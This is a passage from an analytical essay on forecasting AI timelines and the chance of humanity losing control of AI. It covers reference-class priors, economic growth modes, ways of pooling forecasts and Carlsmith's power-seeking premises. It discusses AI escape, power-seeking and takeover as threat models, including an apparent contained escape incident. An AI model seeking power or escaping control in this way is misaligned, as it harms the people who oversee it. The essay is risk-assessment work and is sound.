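Davidson considers the first of these the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures have the best data. That ranking looks wise now, because after the AI results of 2026, the old rate at which conjectures were resolved no longer holds even in mathematics.

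He settled on 1/300, which gives $16/380$, or about 4%, by 2036 if each calendar year counts as an attempt. It is also reasonable to count each 1% increase in total research work as an attempt, which gives 8%, or each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems, which gives 15%. These figures are higher because both quantities were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

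This method doesn't account for how close AI already is to AGI, which Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists among its weaknesses. Running the calendar-year version again at the end of 2026, with 71 failures and ten years left, gives $10/380$, or 2.6%. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen since 2021 because the only new input is six more years without AGI. In 2022 this weakness seemed to make the near-term estimates too high, but today it makes them look far too low.

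Davidson meant the result as a starting point for adding other evidence, and it is useful for that. Raising the probability from 8% to 50% requires evidence that is $0.92/0.08 = 11.5$ times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The growth in time horizons since 2021 plausibly meets that standard, at least for someone who thinks that benchmarks measure progress towards general AI. A few decades of failure are unsurprising for a hard technology, so seventy years of work without AGI isn't enough reason to dismiss it. In this framework, a chance below about 5% has to come mainly from having expected, before anyone started, that the work would take centuries.

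### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred model has three periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before.

| Mode | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

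The 6.3 years is the model's estimate of the doubling time that industrial growth is approaching. The actual economy was doubling roughly every 15 years, which he took to mean that the transition from farming was still under way.

Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 246 and industry by about 144. If another mode begins and the factor is similar, the economy will double every

$$\frac{6.3 \text{ years}}{246} \approx 1.3 \text{ weeks} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{6.3 \text{ years}}{144} \approx 2.3 \text{ weeks}.$$

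Hanson estimated in 2008 that if a new economic transition followed the pattern of earlier ones, the world economy would come to double in a week to a month (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that machine intelligence at or above the human level "would do nicely" as the cause.

Past transitions give a much vaguer estimate of the next transition's date than of its speed. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, which puts the next transition in 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2162, depending on the mode and the model. Three of those years had passed before he revised the paper in 2000. He also tested the models on data that stopped in 1900. His preferred model predicted the industrial doubling time almost exactly but put the transition to industry at 2060 instead of 2020, and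 he concluded that the method is less reliable for timing than for growth rates. Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later restatement, keeps roughly the same window and adds that the new mode might last only a year or so before something else changed.

With only three modes and two transitions, it's hard to be sure that modes exist at all. The same history could be one continuous acceleration, as *a note on historical economic growth* points out. But the simplest curve of that kind has a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the human population, found that it reached infinity in 2026, and titled their paper in *Science* "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". That date passed three weeks ago. Hanson's best fit of such a curve to world output reached infinity in 2004.

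Economists have a more general objection to forecasts of explosive growth. If AI replaces human labour, output depends only on things the economy can make more of, such as machines and software. Suppose output is proportional to $K^{\alpha}$, where $K$ is the stock of those things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* argues that growth then accelerates without limit if $\alpha$ is above 1, but that diminishing returns eventually slow it if $\alpha$ is even slightly below 1.

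The eventual slowdown may come only after $K$ has grown a great deal. If a fixed share of output goes into making more $K$, the growth rate is proportional to $K^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 0.95$, $K$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million, before the growth rate halves. The objection rules out infinite growth, which nobody should have expected, but still allows an enormous boom. It would be much stronger with evidence that $\alpha$ is well below 1, for instance because land, energy or slow experiments hold back output.

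An AI company could have a superintelligent system for years before the effects appeared in world output, particularly if people still did the physical work. Even a reliable date for a new growth mode therefore wouldn't establish when superintelligence would arrive.

### Electricity and other general technologies

The sceptics compare AI with electricity, a general technology like steam and the computer, and the spread of electricity gives a rough schedule for AI. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century, and they passed half only around 1920, nearly forty years after the station opened. If AI able to do all remote work arrived in 2030 and spread at the same pace, it would do about half of that work by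 the late 2060s.

So far AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. About three years after ChatGPT's release, AI was used in 5.7% of work tasks, while electric motors took nearly two decades to supply almost 5% of factory power. The two measures aren't really comparable, since a worker can try a chatbot in an afternoon without rebuilding anything, but that ease is a reason to expect quicker adoption, at least for office work.

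This class can also be used to estimate how often a major technology starts a new growth mode. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 technologies that transformed whole societies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. At most four of them (domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the steam engine and the factory system) started one of Hanson's modes. Electricity, railways and computers were very important but left growth within the industrial mode. Laplace's rule gives a probability of $5/26$, or 19%, that the next technology on the list will start a new mode.

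The right reference class for AI depends on the milestone. Electricity is a good precedent for how long hospitals, armies and power companies will take to hand their work to AI, and so for when AI could become self-sufficient or gradually disempower people. It is a poor precedent for when superintelligence will first exist, because AI can help design better AI, while electrical equipment couldn't improve its own design, and AI companies adopt their own models without the forty-year delay seen with electricity.

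## Combining the forecasts

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive and estimates of whether people could control it mostly come from different people, who use different definitions. Estimating the chance that people will lose control within, say, five years requires combining the two. Obvious shortcuts, such as multiplying two averages or adding medians, can give badly wrong answers.

### Losing control by a given year

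Let $A$ be the year superintelligence arrives and $L$ the year people lose control. If only superintelligence could cause the loss, the chance of it happening by year $T$ would be

$$P(L \le T) = \sum_{t \le T} P(A = t)\, P(L \le T \mid A = t).$$

Each term multiplies the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year by the chance that people lose control by $T$ if it arrives then. Each year has its own term because a superintelligence that arrives earlier has more time to get out of control before $T$.

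Suppose superintelligence can arrive only at the end of a year, and each full year after that has a 10% chance of loss of control. The table shows the chance of loss of control by the end of year 5.

| Arrival at the end of year | Chance of arrival | Full years left | Chance of loss in that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 | 34% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 3 | 27% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 15% | 2 | 19% | 2.9% |
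| 4 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 8% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 63% | | | 12.7% |

The steady 10% annual risk is made up, and the real risk may not be steady. Christiano expects that if people lose control, they will lose it during the intelligence explosion, which would put most of the risk near the moment of arrival. A single 20% risk on arrival gives a five-year total of 12.6%, nearly the same as the steady risk, but it gives 6% by the end of year 2, compared with 1% for the steady risk. Past transfers of power are little help in choosing the number because estimates based on them range from 6% to 72%.

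A less capable AI might also escape for good before any superintelligence exists. Let $E$ be the chance of that happening by year $T$, and let $S$ be the sum above, worked out for the cases in which it doesn't happen. Then

$$P(L \le T) = E + (1 - E)\,S.$$

With $E$ at 4% and $S$ at 12.7%, the total is about 16%. $E$ has to mean a lasting loss of control, so it excludes incidents that people stopped, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A contained escape would still change $S$. It might lower $S$ by frightening governments into acting, or raise it by revealing that safeguards work less well than people thought.

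The factor $(1 - E)$ keeps the formula from counting the same futures twice. This correction is small here, but it is large when someone adds up the chances of many routes to disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how slightly overestimating each of many routes can make almost anything look likely. Eight routes with a 15% chance each add up to 120%, which is impossible. The chance of at least one is 73% if the routes are independent, but it could be close to 15% if the same weakness in training lies behind all eight.

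### Early arrival and risk go together

Multiplying one group's average chance of arrival by another group's average chance of losing control can misstate the chance that both happen, because both may depend on how fast AI develops. Suppose fast and slow development are equally likely. If arrival and loss of control are both more likely when development is fast, multiplying the averages gives too low a figure.

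| | Superintelligence by 2030 | Loss of control if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Slow world | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Average | 50% | 25% | 17% |

The true chance of both events is 17%, but multiplying the two averages gives 12.5%. The product is too low because the world with the high chance of arrival also has the high risk.

Multiplication itself isn't at fault. If superintelligence does arrive by 2030, the world is probably a fast one, with a chance of 80%. The risk given arrival is therefore

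$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 34\%,$$

and 50% times 34% is 17%, as it should be. The mistake is to use 25%, which is the answer of someone who pictures superintelligence turning up in an average world. A survey that asks about risk "if superintelligence is built", without giving a date, invites exactly this answer.

There are good reasons to expect early arrival and high risk to go together. If superintelligence comes early, researchers have less time to learn how to align AI, governments have less time to write rules, and whatever made progress fast beforehand may keep it fast afterwards. But later arrival could also raise the risk, because other AI systems might already control factories, power grids and armies. If the two risks in the table were swapped, the joint chance would fall to 8%. The reasons for linking early arrival with high risk seem stronger for sudden takeovers in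 the next few years, but this is much less clear for gradual disempowerment.

The same problem arises when combining forecasts from different people instead of hypothetical scenarios. People who expect superintelligence soon also tend to think it dangerous. To estimate a group's view of the joint risk, an analyst should multiply each person's timeline probability by that person's risk probability, then combine the products. Combining the timelines and risks separately ignores the correlation between them.

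### Adding up the stages

Forecasters often divide the development of superintelligence into stages and give a median time for each, but adding these medians usually doesn't give the median for the total time. Suppose there are two independent stages, one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking 1 year and a 40% chance of taking 10. The median for each stage is 1 year, but the chance that both take 1 year is only 36%, so the median for the total is 11 years.

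| Total time | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Both stages are quick | 36% |
| 11 years | One is quick and one is slow | 48% |
| 20 years | Both are slow | 16% |

The total has only a 36% chance of being 2 years, and its median is 11 years. Averages do add, so two stages that each take 4.6 years on average take 9.2 years together. But an average is not very useful for AI timelines, because a small chance that something takes centuries, or never happens, outweighs all the other possibilities in the average.

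Scenarios are prone to a similar error. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, each continuing from the last. A story that always follows the most likely next step leaves out delays, even though at least one step will probably be delayed. A step can finish early by no more than its short planned length, but it can finish decades late. This is one reason a scenario's date can be earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

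The size of the error depends on whether the stages are independent. If the two stages are always quick or slow together, the total has a 60% chance of being 2 years and a 40% chance of being 20, so the median really is 2. The stages of AI research are probably partly correlated. An AI whose research taste improves quickly would shorten every stage from automated coding to superintelligence, whereas slow experiments in biology might delay only the last one. The practical solution is to draw a random time for each stage, add the times, and repeat this thousands of times, as the AI Futures Model does. The draws have to reflect the causes that the stages share, or the simulation will wrongly treat the stages as independent.

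People may never lose control of AI, so a median date for that loss can be misleading. If superintelligence has an 85% chance of ever arriving, and people have a 50% chance of losing control of it if it does, the chance of loss by this route is about 43%. Because this is below 50%, the median date is "never", even for someone who thinks the next three years are very dangerous. Forecasts of losing control should give the chance by several dates instead of a median year.

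### Pooling forecasts that disagree

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of losing control by 2035 at 1%, 10% and 60%. There are three common ways of turning these into one number. The mean is about 24% and the median is 10%. The third method converts each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and takes their geometric mean:

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.60}{0.40}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.119,$$

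which converts back to a probability of about 11%.

Extreme answers affect the methods very differently. If the most sceptical of the three says 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean hardly changes, the median doesn't change at all, and the geometric mean of odds drops to 2.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI, the worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The mean of the two is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%.

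Defenders of the arithmetic mean assume that one of several models of the world is roughly right, but that we don't know which. The right probability is then the average of the models' probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post defending this method, gives another argument. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, every event should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. An analyst can scale the numbers up to 100%, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

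People who prefer the geometric mean of odds think an extreme forecast usually has a reason behind it. Someone who says 0.01% is claiming to know a lot more than someone who says 1%, but the two answers affect the arithmetic mean almost equally. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of pooling forecasts of world politics, and the geometric mean of odds did better than both the mean and the median. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, several readers cited similar results for questions on Metaculus.

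Those questions had answers within months, and the forecasters had practised on many others like them. Nobody has a track record of forecasting loss of control, so an extreme answer may reflect overconfidence as easily as knowledge. A single 0% also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method to the AI Impacts survey because in nearly every year some respondents' curves were practically at 0 or 1. When he replaced the extreme values with milder ones, the result depended heavily on which values he counted as extreme. Replacing everything below 10% or above 90% roughly reproduced the arithmetic mean.

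The median suits a group that contains some careless or confused answers, because it doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are. But it also ignores how strongly people disagree. If 51 people say 1% and 49 say 60%, the median is 1%, and it jumps to 60% when two people switch from 1% to 60%.

For loss of control, the mean seems the most defensible of the three. Worried and sceptical forecasters mostly have the same information but disagree about which picture of AI is right, and the mean is meant for that kind of disagreement. The choice still makes a sixfold difference in the institute's study, so a pooled number should always appear with the range behind it.

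None of these methods accounts for how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two experts both give an event a 10% chance, then each finds separate evidence that triples the odds, raising both estimates to 25%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and arrive at 50%. If both experts had read the same evidence in one report, the right answer would still be 25%.

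Many of the November 2026 forecasts are closer to the second case, because METR's report on Anthropic had influenced them. Suppose three people start at 10% and all move to 25% after reading it. Treating their updates as independent evidence would multiply the original odds by 27, a factor of 3 for each person, which gives 75%. Their agreement has some value because it shows that the report persuades people who think about AI in similar ways, but it adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

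### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to build up a probability of this kind step by step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them carry out those plans. A system could meet these conditions without being superintelligent. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

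| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
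| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first five premises are enough for loss of control, so his estimates imply a 5.4% chance of it. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The two premises at 40% reduce the total the most. Developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet, and Carlsmith thought testing, monitoring and limits on its abilities might achieve that, though he expected it to be very hard to build one that would never seek power in any circumstances. He also thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the end of human power. Raising both numbers to 70% and leaving the others unchanged would increase the total from 5% to 16%.

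Carlsmith's combined estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Separating the premises shows which number new evidence should change. Someone who is now certain that such systems will exist by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. Tadepalli's objection to the November 2026 forecasts is another example. If a forecaster raises the chance of automated AI research from 30% to 60% because of METR's report, but keeps the chance that such research then leads to TED-AI at 50%, the joint chance rises from 15% to 30%. Raising both numbers because of the same report would count some of the evidence twice, unless an earlier start also leaves more time for the second step before the deadline.

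Changing only the probability of Carlsmith's first premise may not be enough, though. If systems arrive in 2028 rather than 2068, there is much less time to solve alignment, so the probabilities of his later premises should probably rise too.

### Whether long chains bias the answer

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that 5% was far too low, partly because of the method. He argued that people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each of $n$ premises about 50%, the product is about $1/2^n$ whatever the question is. Three premises give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

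Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky blamed three habits: not revising later estimates enough when assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, overlooking other possible routes to the same result, and preferring middling probabilities.

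A small model shows how much the first habit can matter. Suppose a disaster needs four things to go wrong. In half of all possible worlds people are bad at this kind of problem, and each thing goes wrong with a chance of 80%. In the other half they are good at it, and the chance is 20%. Each step has a 50% chance on average, so careless multiplication gives

$$0.5^4 \approx 6\%.$$

Suppose four things must all go wrong, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so in half of the possible worlds and a 20% chance in the other half. The chance that all four go wrong is the average of $0.8^4$ and $0.2^4$, about 21%. Each failure is evidence that we are in the worse half, so it makes the next failure more likely. Given that the earlier steps have gone wrong, the correct chances for the four steps are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. A forecaster who puts every step near 50% may think each number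 looks modest, but will get a total of about 6%, which is too low.

In 2023, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked them to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. Their medians for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The gap doesn't show which number was better, and it arises partly because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. But it is a reason not to build a group's joint forecast from its median answer to each step.

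Carlsmith accepted that these biases exist, but replied that some conclusions do require many things to happen. The chance that somebody will win the lottery, be eaten by a shark and be struck by lightning on the same day should be tiny, and it isn't a mistake to estimate it in steps. On this view, a good argument has as many premises as the subject needs, and states any common cause as a separate premise. He thought the case for AI catastrophe needed at least three premises: the AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. In his three-premise version he gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because he had chosen the numbers to be consistent with the longer version.

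Carlsmith had also restated the argument positively, as a list of ways in which things could turn out fine, and got a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. Soares replied that this keeps the bias, because only one item on such a list has to be true. He suggested listing what survival requires instead. If it requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might well survive even if not all three conditions held, which seems right. The exercise is still useful because it can reveal a contradiction in a forecaster's estimates, such as a 5% chance of disaster from one list and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other.

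Soares's figures suggest that the number of premises explained only a small part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. He gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the short version, which multiply to 77%, and his quick numbers for all six premises multiplied to 69%. Splitting the argument further lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, but it was still more than 60 points above Carlsmith's. Most of that gap came from beliefs about AI. For example, Soares thought that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could very likely go on to disempower humanity, so people would rarely get a warning of that size and survive it. Carlsmith was sympathetic enough to consider raising his probability for the fifth premise. Soares also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had wasted Covid-19, whereas Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl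 and Three Mile Island.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster can check for the bias by also estimating the final outcome directly. If the two estimates differ a lot, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI before 2028 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability, a reader has to put the slowdown back in:

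$$P(\text{arrival}) = P(\text{none})\,P(\text{arrival} \mid \text{none}) + P(\text{slowdown})\,P(\text{arrival} \mid \text{slowdown}).$$

If a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, and the AI has a 10% chance of arriving in time despite one, their range becomes 30% to 54%. The 20% and 10% are invented, and someone who thinks a slowdown by then is very unlikely can use the original range nearly unchanged.

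There is a catch in the phrase "assuming no slowdown", because slowdowns are more likely when AI is improving alarmingly fast. Return to the fast and slow worlds, where superintelligence has an 80% and a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody interferes. Suppose governments step in with a chance of 40% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, and that this always prevents arrival by 2030. The overall chance of arrival is

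$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 33\%.$$

A simple discount multiplies the average chance of arrival without interference (50%) by the average chance of no slowdown (75%), which gives a different answer, 37.5%. This is wrong because "no slowdown" can mean either that something stopped governments from ever acting or that they happened not to act. The chance of arrival is 50% in the first case, which is what forecasters who add the condition usually seem to mean. It is 44% in the second, because governments' inaction is a sign that AI hadn't become alarming, and 44% is the correct figure to multiply by 75%.

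A slowdown can change the risk given arrival as well as the chance of arrival. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of arrival and a 34% risk given arrival gave a 17% chance of both. If a slowdown cut these to 20% and 15%, the joint chance would be 3%, and a 25% chance of such a slowdown would bring the overall figure to 13.5%. The risk given arrival falls only if people use the extra time well. A pause that binds only careful companies could give careless ones the lead, and Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to put pressure on everyone else.

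Published forecasts can change these chances. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they give their forecast as the main reason. Mowshowitz notes that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together. A forecast that frightens people into acting would help prevent what it describes, as an epidemic warning does when it leads people to stay at home.

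Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown, and that publishing a probability $f$ creates a chance of $f/2$ that governments block it. Publishing 60% would bring the true chance down to 42%. Publishing 42% would worry people less, and the true chance would be 47%. The only forecast that remains correct after people have read it satisfies

$$f = 0.6\left(1 - \frac{f}{2}\right),$$

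which gives about 46%.

Forecasts can also speed up AI development instead of slowing it. A government that reads that its rival could have superintelligence in 2027 may decide to race, and an investor who believes in short timelines may pay for the computing power that makes them shorter. Both reactions are happening, and nobody knows which is stronger. More than a thousand AI company employees have asked for the means to slow down, while the companies keep spending.

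Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by publishing separate numbers: the chance of arrival and of losing control without a slowdown, the same chances with one, and the chance of a slowdown. Governments would then have the comparison they need to make a decision. The forecasts would also be easier to score afterwards, whether or not a slowdown had happened.
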